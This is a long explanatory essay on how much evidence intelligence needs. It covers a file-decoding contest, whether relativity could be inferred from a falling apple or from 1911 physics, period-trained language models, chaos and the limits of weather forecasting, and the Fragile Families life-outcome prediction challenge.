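In 2022, after an argument about whether real people could do what the story describes, a reader set up an online contest to test this. Contestants received a binary file with a cover story about aliens. They had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, and they could work together.

The file was a list of 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The rule that generated it moves along the list, adding new numbers to the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, are both between −2 and 2, it adds a × b + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds half of a and moves on one place. The contestants solved it in two days. One recognized that each block of 64 bits was a number in a standard computer format, several noticed pairs such as 1.15 and −1.15, and another saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones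 and worked out the rest of the rule. The resulting program, about 20 lines long, reproduced all 134,080 bits.

The organizer counted this as a point in favor of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format, which the organizer regretted. It also contained the complete run of the process, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements from a much larger system. The process could also have been more complicated.

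A skeptic of Yudkowsky's claim made another file, with seven-bit packets and an unusual color encoding, and a reader soon found a photograph of a bismuth crystal in it. The reader compressed the file to about 742,000 bytes at best, and 465,000 of those encoded random noise that the skeptic had added to the picture. Anyone who worked out the random-number generator could have removed those bytes too, but would have learned nothing more about bismuth.

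The contest's organizer then posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge*. The script that generated the new file was about as long and complex as the solution to the first puzzle, and used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists. It took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so even testing a guess was slow. The organizer would have been "shocked" if anyone solved the puzzle. Nobody appears to have published a solution.

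The two generating programs are of similar length, so the error bound for Solomonoff induction is about the same for both files. People have to search for the program, and they solved one file in two days, but apparently no one has solved the other. The comparison would be stronger if as many people had tried as hard on the second file, but it appeared soon after the first, and one commenter thought that many readers had already used up their effort and interest.

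## Could relativity be inferred from an apple, or from the evidence of 1911?

The contestants who decoded the list of 2,095 numbers could be sure of their answer because their program reproduced every bit of the file. Physicists rarely have that assurance, because several laws may predict the same observations. When that happens, nobody can tell from those observations alone, even in principle, which law is true. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability.

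Bayes' rule shows why intelligence can't make up for a lack of identifiability. For two theories A and B and an observation x:

odds of A over B after seeing x = odds before × P(x | A) / P(x | B)

If both theories give x the same probability, the ratio on the right is 1 and observing x doesn't change the odds. A thousand more observations of the same kind wouldn't change them either. The observer may still prefer the simpler theory, but they had that preference before making any of these observations.

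More often, the predictions of two theories differ, but only slightly. Suppose they differ by d, and each measurement has an independent random error of typical size s. Averaging about (s/d)² measurements brings the error of the average down to d. Detecting an effect a thousand times smaller than the error of a single measurement therefore takes about a million measurements.

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that mass curves space and time, is a useful test case because people have made strong claims about how little evidence a superintelligence would need to infer it.

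### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis", and would do so "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He claimed that the system would be seriously considering the theory, not that it would conclude the theory was true, and he allowed that it might rank Newtonian mechanics higher. He added that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

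At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 0.5 cm by the second frame and another 1.6 cm by the third. An observer can calculate an acceleration from these distances. But some constant acceleration fits any three positions, so the observer would need at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, made the case against the claim in 2023. He took it to mean that the system would give these theories a high probability, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach the system a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, points near its middle move further across the image than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But later frames mostly repeat earlier ones. By the result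 of Bialek and colleagues, each doubling of the number of frames adds only about half a bit of information about the acceleration.

None of these frames shows that masses attract each other, which is the central claim of Newton's theory. Two apples that fall side by side speed up equally in the same direction and don't visibly approach each other. titotal points out that this is evidence against Newton's theory for an observer who knows nothing about the Earth.

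He also calculates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart. His figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, but the correct figure is still far too small for a webcam to detect. The force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons and the acceleration about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared. If nothing else acted on the apples, each would move 1.3 nanometers in ten seconds, about ten times the width of an atom. If a pixel covers a millimeter and software can locate an apple to a tenth of a pixel, the measurement error is 75,000 times this movement. Averaging to reduce the error to the size of the movement would take more than five billion ten-second clips.

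That calculation assumes the errors are independent. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction, and two neighboring apples may change the airflow so that it pushes them together. As with the Facebook survey of vaccinations, collecting more data doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

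Many other explanations would fit the same falling apple. titotal suggests that the camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating upward, that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that objects might naturally accelerate. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, whose center is millions of times farther away than anything in view. An observer who prefers simple explanations could reasonably consider it unlikely. The observer also couldn't confirm from the webcam footage that gravity weakens with the square of distance, because raising an apple by a meter weakens the Earth's pull by only about one part in three million.

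Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom over the two centimeters the apple falls in three frames.

titotal illustrated his argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated, by software that included neither theory of gravity. A real photograph might contain more clues, but the system would first have to work out that it was looking at a photograph.

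### Other clues in the picture

Some readers objected that a picture contains more than positions. Shadows show where the light comes from, and colored fringes along edges show that the lens bends some colors more than others. From these clues, an observer could learn much more about light and lenses than about gravity. A webcam also records only three color values per pixel, which is too few to reconstruct the spectrum of the light. Relativity grew out of the fact that light travels at a finite speed that is the same for every observer. Light crosses a meter in about three billionths of a second, and a webcam frame lasts roughly ten million times as long, so the video would look the same if light traveled instantly.

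A more ambitious reply starts from the existence of the apple. Apples are made of atoms, and a system that worked out which simple laws allow stable matter and living things might favor quantum mechanics and relativity over Newton's physics. But the system would already have to know that the red patch is a physical object made of smaller parts, and three webcam frames don't show that.

The best defense of Yudkowsky's claim is that proposing a theory takes much less evidence than confirming it. A system that explored mathematics widely enough could write down Einstein's equations without seeing any frames. In that sense the claim may well be true, but the frames would contribute almost nothing to the result. titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations. To use a theory, a system needs some reason to rank it above the many others that fit the same three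 frames.

Simplicity might be that reason. Einstein's field equations fit on a single line, and a mind familiar with curved geometry might find them as natural as Newton's law. But how natural they look depends on what else the mind knows. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes judging new theories partly by how well their structure fits that of theories physicists have already validated. By that standard, general relativity would have looked very unlikely given the physics of 1900, but more likely than Newtonian gravity given the physics available after 1905, when Einstein published special relativity. The paper presents this as a reconstruction and does not claim that Einstein reasoned this way. The reconstruction suggests that even a theory's starting odds can depend on earlier evidence, and three frames of an apple contain none of the evidence that physicists gathered between Newton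 and 1905.

### The evidence available in 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a test with much more evidence: training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it would discover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) draws on an article in *Nature* to describe the proposal and some early attempts at similar tests.

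By 1911, physicists had measurements that no webcam could supply. The table compares the two theories' predictions for four quantities. Inertial mass is an object's resistance to acceleration, and gravitational mass is how strongly gravity acts on it. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

| Quantity | Newtonian gravity | General relativity | Measured by 1911? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance an apple falls in three frames | 2.2 cm | The same, to within the width of an atom | Yes |
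| Ratio of inertial to gravitational mass | Could be anything, and physicists set it to 1 | Exactly 1 | Yes, to about one part in a billion |
| Shift in Mercury's orbit not due to the known planets | 0 | 43 arcseconds a century | Yes |
| Bending of starlight at the edge of the Sun | At most 0.87 arcseconds | 1.75 arcseconds | No, first measured in 1919 |

Mercury was the only clear discrepancy. (titotal gives it as 38 arcseconds, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.) Astronomers had explained it with an undiscovered planet near the Sun, called Vulcan. Changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016 would also produce the discrepancy, but would give the wrong motion for the Moon. So the discrepancy alone couldn't identify Einstein's theory, but it could still count in the theory's favor. Suppose Vulcan's unknown mass and orbit made every discrepancy from 0 to 100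 arcseconds equally likely. A result within 1 arcsecond of 43 would then have a 2% probability under the Vulcan explanation. General relativity has no adjustable number here and predicts such a result almost with certainty, so the measurement multiplies the odds of relativity against Vulcan by about 50, or between 5 and 6 bits of evidence.

Unlike the apple, the evidence of 1911 could therefore help separate Einstein's theory from its rivals, but only once someone had written the theory down.

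### Could learning from data have produced the theory?

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that large language models (LLMs) could not have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew. Zahavy divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction works out the consequences of given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact.

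Zahavy argues that induction fails in this case because the data were too scarce. A learning system improves by reducing its prediction errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. A system that looked for the shortest description of the data might well have kept Newton's theory and added the hypothetical planet Vulcan, because curved geometry complicates the description before simplifying it. Deduction could not have supplied Einstein's principles either, because it has to start from them.

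That leaves abduction. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would hit the floor just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein's memory of physical sensations made this jump possible, and that LLMs cannot make it because they learn only from text. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

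The history supports the claim that data were scarce, but there can be evidence against a theory even when none of its predictions have been wrong. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity's limit on how fast anything can travel. Zahavy thinks an AI system could plausibly notice a contradiction of this kind in the scientific literature. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was another clue, because Newton's theory had to assume it and Einstein's could explain it. But it would have been a weak clue for a system that only looked for short descriptions, since stating the equality as an extra rule takes just a few symbols.

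Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the jump is weaker, because it rests on the history of physics and the nature of LLMs, without an experiment. Physical sensation may have helped Einstein, but a reasoner could also reach the idea by listing explanations. titotal's rival explanation of the falling apple, an accelerating spaceship, is essentially Einstein's elevator. An observer can't infer Newton's law from the video because acceleration would also explain the fall, and Einstein started from that same ambiguity to develop a better theory.

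Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. It might even avoid some of his mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to recover from this error.

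Given this concession, a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for LLMs. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete library from 1911 would include it. Testing for the jump would require a cutoff before 1907.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that Einstein built general relativity from principles, not from data about Mercury. The theory did come from principles, but Mercury played a part later. By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that his 1913 theory could not explain the planet's orbit. On November 18 he announced that his new equations could, and a week later he presented their final form. A single astronomical measurement was useful at that stage because his principles had already ruled out most of the alternatives.

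Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks the ability to judge which of many new ideas deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so a model has little text to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues do not think AI lacks creativity, and they cite OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and Anthropic's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But as of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

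### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models only on old text. The largest with public results is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its loss, which is higher for less probable text, rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. We would expect this pattern from a model that doesn't know the future, but it doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted these events from the text available in 1930. The loss combines the model's mistakes with uncertainty that no reader of that text could have removed.

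They also tested whether talkie could learn to write computer programs from a few examples, although its training text predates digital computers. Its only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, attempted Einstein's problem more directly by training a model on text from before 1900 and giving it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the ideas. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment,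 so it did not have to come up with the most important step toward general relativity on its own.

Even the near miss is hard to interpret, because the versions of this model have different cutoffs. In the notes to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version with stricter filtering, Hla acknowledges that the standard version's training text includes some from after 1900. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, was trained partly on physics texts from as late as 1904. In 1900, Max Planck had introduced the idea that energy comes in separate amounts. According to Hla, the knowledge of *GPT-1905*, a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens, includes Planck's early work.

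A third model, TypewriterLM, comes closest to Hassabis's cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. They tested it and other historical models on events from before and after each model's cutoff, and on multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, where random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the results, with a small modern model for comparison.

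| Model | Parameters | Training text | Events before the cutoff recalled with the correct year | Score on the harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's model) | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens, to 1900 | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, to 1913 | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, to 1930 | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Modern text, to 2025 | Not tested | 51.6% |

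All these projects have trouble keeping later information out of their models. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues tested the historical models and detected knowledge of fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoffs. TypewriterLM still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to volumes of long-running series cataloged under the year each series began.

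A leakage rate below 1% is less reassuring for a test about relativity, because a single later physics article might reveal the answer. Scientific journals are also long-running series, so this kind of dating error could easily let such an article through.

### Missing information or weak models

The failures of these models are very weak evidence about whether the evidence of their time was sufficient. Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder science questions, and a model that can't answer grade-school questions will not discover relativity, whatever evidence it is given. Comparing the old models with a modern one is somewhat unfair, because the questions are in modern English. On a separate test of everyday situations, rewriting the questions in an older style raised the score of Hla's model from 32% to 36%. Even so, the modern model is far ahead, though it is only slightly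 larger than Hla's.

To find out how much of talkie's weakness comes from its training text, Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web pages. The modern model did better on average, and removing questions nobody in 1930 could have answered closed only about half the gap. They suspect the rest comes from differences in subject matter and errors in scanning old books. In a separate experiment using equal amounts of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts got only 30% of the benefit that models got from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

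All three historical models learned mostly or entirely from English text, but Einstein published his papers on relativity in German, so a model trained on an English-language library from 1911 might know less about the problem than a German physics student did at the time. The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text.

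An experiment on planetary orbits distinguishes better between the two explanations, because the experimenters knew the data were sufficient. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something from them but produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. Since one law covered every system, the failure came from the way the model learned, not from missing information. But the model was specialized for orbits, so its failure doesn't show what a general reasoning system would infer from the same data.

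A fairer version of Hassabis's test would need stricter rules than previous attempts have used. In one proposed protocol, a committee picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and removes all later knowledge from the training data. The team running the test then describes the unsolved problem without emphasizing the clues that turned out to matter, so it could not supply the elevator thought experiment. The system may request any experiment that was feasible at the time, and passes if its theory is equivalent to or better than the historical one. Allowing experiments makes the test more realistic, but the test then no longer measures what a system can infer from a fixed body of evidence.

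Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Designers can make sure that the data are enough to identify these laws and that no book describes them, which avoids both missing information and leakage. If AI systems found simple theories in such worlds and rediscovered relativity from old evidence, but produced nothing comparable in present-day physics, Shalyt and colleagues would take this as a sign that the obstacle may lie partly in physics itself. The remaining theories might be too complex, or might differ from existing ones only in ways that no feasible experiment can measure.

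## When small measurement errors grow: chaos and the weather

Even a physicist who knows the right laws can't predict a system exactly without knowing its present state exactly, and no instrument is perfectly precise. Often this hardly matters. An astronomer who places Jupiter slightly wrong tonight will still place it only slightly wrong next year. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow exponentially, so a limit on measurement becomes a limit on prediction. If the starting error is e₀ and the growth rate is λ, then:

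error after time t = e₀ exp(λt)

The forecast is usable until the error reaches whatever size the forecaster can tolerate:

horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / e₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.1°C and can tolerate an error of 3.2°C can forecast ten days ahead, because the error takes five doublings to grow that large. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten doublings, or only about 20 days, and a second thousandfold improvement adds another 20.

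Halving the starting error takes one more bit of information about the present state and extends the forecast by two days. As with flips of the bent coin, each halving takes four times as many measurements, so extending the forecast by 20 days would take a million times as many, and by 40 days a trillion times as many. The returns to data diminish sharply, but the formula still allows a forecast of any length to someone who can measure precisely enough.

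### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

In a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson argue that nobody can measure a chaotic system precisely enough to predict its distant future. They are partly replying to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew the position of every object and every force acting on it, and so could predict the future with certainty. They answer that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. Better instruments and computers can remove some of the uncertainty, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees that some remains at the scale of atoms. Chaos can then amplify it until it affects things people can see. If an error the width of an atom doubled every two days, it would reach a meter in about 66 days.

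They conclude that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence. The argument is sound where errors do grow from the atomic scale upward, but human forecasters may still be far below the limit this sets on prediction. A more capable forecaster could get a smaller starting error from the same instruments by combining their readings better, and could use a more accurate model of how the system changes. Weather is a good test because meteorologists have spent 60 years trying to measure how much forecasts can still improve.

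### Where the two-week limit came from

A panel of meteorologists led by Jule Charney ran computer models of the atmosphere from slightly different starting points. In the most realistic model, errors doubled every five days. From this the panel estimated in 1966 that the limit of predictability was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer", as *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recounts. An error that doubles every five days grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate depended heavily on the size of the initial errors.

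Meteorologists usually credit the two-week limit to Edward Lorenz, according to *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024). But Lorenz wrote in 1969 of "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he could not rigorously defend his assumptions. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes the limit as a reasonable extrapolation from early results, like Moore's law, rather than fundamental physics.

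Lorenz also gave a reason to expect an absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In the atmosphere, small errors in small features grow faster than large errors in large ones. A mistake about one thunderstorm soon becomes a mistake about the surrounding storm system. Each further improvement in measurement therefore adds less forecast time than the one before, and the total may be finite even if the measurements become perfect. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, the gains could never exceed ten days. Many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this behavior.

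In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, looked for this ceiling with the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each of six dates, they ran ten forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. When the differences were as large as today's measurement uncertainty, it took 10 to 12 days for the forecasts to become no more alike than the weather on randomly chosen days. When the differences were a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. Their results closely fit the equation

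dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and b is the error that storms and other small-scale processes add even after a perfect start. While ε is small, the error grows as if it had started at ε₀ + b/a instead of ε₀. Reducing ε₀ far below b/a therefore gains almost nothing, and even a perfect start gives a horizon of only about

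(1/a) ln(1 + a × tolerance / b)

Better measurements can extend weather forecasts only up to a ceiling, which the simple formula for chaos doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues estimate that once measurements are ten times better than today's, further improvements might add only hours or even minutes. Halving the current error in a forecast's starting conditions could still add about two days. By 2019, forecasts of large-scale weather were useful about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier.

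The experiment's main weakness is that it compares a model with itself, so it measures how fast errors grow in the model, which may not be how fast they grow in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of forecasts on a finer-grained American model with different physics, and the errors grew at a similar rate. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but the researchers accept that better models might change the estimate.

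### What AI weather models have changed

A physical model calculates the weather from equations of fluid motion. An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time to the next. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced one of the first highly accurate models of this kind. It produced a 10-day global forecast in under a minute and, on 90% of 1,380 measures, outperformed the best physical system that made single forecasts. Forecasting centers now use such models routinely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have outperformed the best physical models at forecasts up to 10 days ahead. They still have difficulty forecasting extremes unlike anything in their training data.

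This success contradicts an old estimate, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to the present one. Neural networks instead learn general patterns of change, and can apply what they learn from one region to another. An estimate of how much data one way of learning needs may therefore be wrong by a huge factor for another.

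AI models have therefore shown that physical models were not making the best use of the available observations. But AI forecasts also stop being useful after about 10 days, so they have not shown that the two-week limit is wrong. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in AI forecasts double every 33 to 37 hours, much as in physical models. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend forecasts by about two weeks, not 20 days.

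### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather at 732 starting times in 2020. Then they compared each forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

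The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at day 10 on average, and each improved by at least 77%. Vonich and Hakim extended the process to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. The table compares the result with ordinary forecasts by a common standard, under which a forecast is useful as long as its predicted departures from the normal upper-air pressure pattern correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual departures.

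| Forecasts | Adjusted using later weather? | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| European physical model, today's measurement errors (Zhang and colleagues) | No | About 10 days |
| The same model, simulated errors ten times smaller (Zhang and colleagues) | No | 13–15 days |
| Pangu-Weather, an AI model, in 24-hour steps (Hassanzadeh and colleagues) | No | 9.3 days |
| GraphCast, adjusted starting conditions (Vonich and Hakim) | Yes | 27.5 days |

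Nobody could have made the 27.5-day forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the weather the model was supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for about a month. They argue that if tiny errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no such starting conditions should exist.

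But the adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its largest improvement was a 21% drop in error at day 4. GraphCast's error had fallen by 62% that day. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### Do errors grow fast enough in AI models?

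The experiment can show the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig had already cast doubt on this in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). They started several forecasts from almost identical conditions, and the differences grew much more slowly in an AI model than in standard models. In 2026 they tested more AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way.

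Later tests had more mixed results. Chen and colleagues examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once. The spread of the forecasts grew realistically at large scales, but the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. The test used a single starting date, and in three of the models the small-scale spread was already near its maximum at the start, so the failure was clear mainly in the fourth. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used an AI model to find the starting errors that grow fastest in cyclone forecasts. These errors also grew fast in a physical model, so AI models can evidently capture some kinds of rapid error growth.

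Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. The second network had learned the average influence of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors. The more detailed data led to worse forecasts here, though they could not have hurt an ideal predictor, which would ignore any detail that didn't help.

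The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of this loss may instead come from errors the model itself adds, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast.

Vonich and Hakim replied to the objection about error growth that their forecasts followed the real weather, not a simulation, so perhaps small-scale errors affect large-scale weather less than most meteorologists believe. Their later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens this reply. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the later weather. Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the average error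 over ten days by 79%, and adjusting the model reduced it by 76%, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

Vonich and Hakim then kept only the changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, which suggests that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that their month-long forecasts show a longer natural limit on predicting the weather, and ask where overfitting begins. The atmosphere may still be predictable for longer than two weeks, but the 27.5-day result is weak evidence of that.

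### Acting often needs less than predicting

Even a firm two-week ceiling on forecasts would limit what an intelligence can achieve less than what it can predict. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright by seeing which way it is leaning and moving the hand. If errors double every two days and someone measures and corrects the system daily, the errors grow by only 41% between corrections, even if the task lasts for years. In principle, half a bit of new information per day is enough to offset the growth of each such error.

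Correction requires timely measurements and enough power over the system. Nobody can steer a hurricane, but an airline can change its routes each morning as new forecasts arrive. People can also avoid depending on a chaotic system. A grower who can't predict frost three weeks ahead can build a heated greenhouse, where a thermostat keeps the temperature steady in any weather.

Averages are often predictable when exact states are not. A forecaster can't say which days will be rainy in a month that is six months away, but can estimate how many there will be. Lorenz noted that some features of the weather are predictable more than a month ahead, especially those connected with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some of their random errors. In an earlier study that Vonich and Hakim cite, averaged forecasts had skill up to about 23 days ahead.

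Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They point out that in more complicated systems the statistics can change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. Averages also don't much help someone who must decide today whether a ship should be in a particular place in 20 days. A more capable planner would try to postpone the decision or choose a plan that works in any weather, but if it could do neither, being unable to predict the weather would limit how well it could act.

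## Predicting human lives and world events

Meteorologists know which quantities a weather forecast needs, even if they can't measure them precisely enough. Nobody knows which facts are needed to predict a child's school grades or the result of an election, and many of the causes leave no record that a forecaster could use. The limit on these predictions is harder to determine than the one chaos places on weather forecasts, because no equation describes how the missing facts affect the outcome.

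### The Fragile Families Challenge

An American study has followed thousands of families who had a child around 2000 in 20 large cities. Its surveys asked about income, the parents' relationship, the neighborhood, the child's behavior at school and much else, five times between birth and age 9 and again at age 15. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15 using only the answers up to age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 160 teams. The teams had 12,942 variables for each child and could train their models on 2,121 families whose outcomes they knew. The organizers then scored the predictions on other families.

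The score was R², which is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best R² was 0.19 for the child's grades and about 0.2 for the family's material hardship. It was only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, and whether the family went through an eviction, a layoff or job training. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller than from predicting the average. Many teams used elaborate machine learning, but the best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

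*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6% of the training families had faced eviction, while 21% had faced a layoff. A forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance of eviction gets a Brier score of 0.056, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between families. An R² of 0.05 would lower that score only to 0.054.

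The size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on its technique. The main cause was therefore probably something all the teams shared. But they shared both the variables and the small set of training families, so we can't tell from this result which of the two limited their accuracy.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these causes with a formula. If X is everything the survey recorded about a child, Y is the child's grades and f(X) is the prediction, then:

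average squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

Children with identical survey records can get different grades. The first term, the irreducible error, measures how widely their grades vary around their shared average, E[Y | X]. The second term, the learning error, measures how far the prediction is from that average. Squared error splits into these two terms in the same way that loss splits into conditional entropy and the excess from a predictor's mistakes.

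Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Each family's main interviewer didn't know the prediction or the grades.

Some of the children's lives had changed after the age-9 survey. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles usually did well at an online school. In the one term the survey asked about, he attended classes from the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. An average over several terms would probably have been easier to predict.

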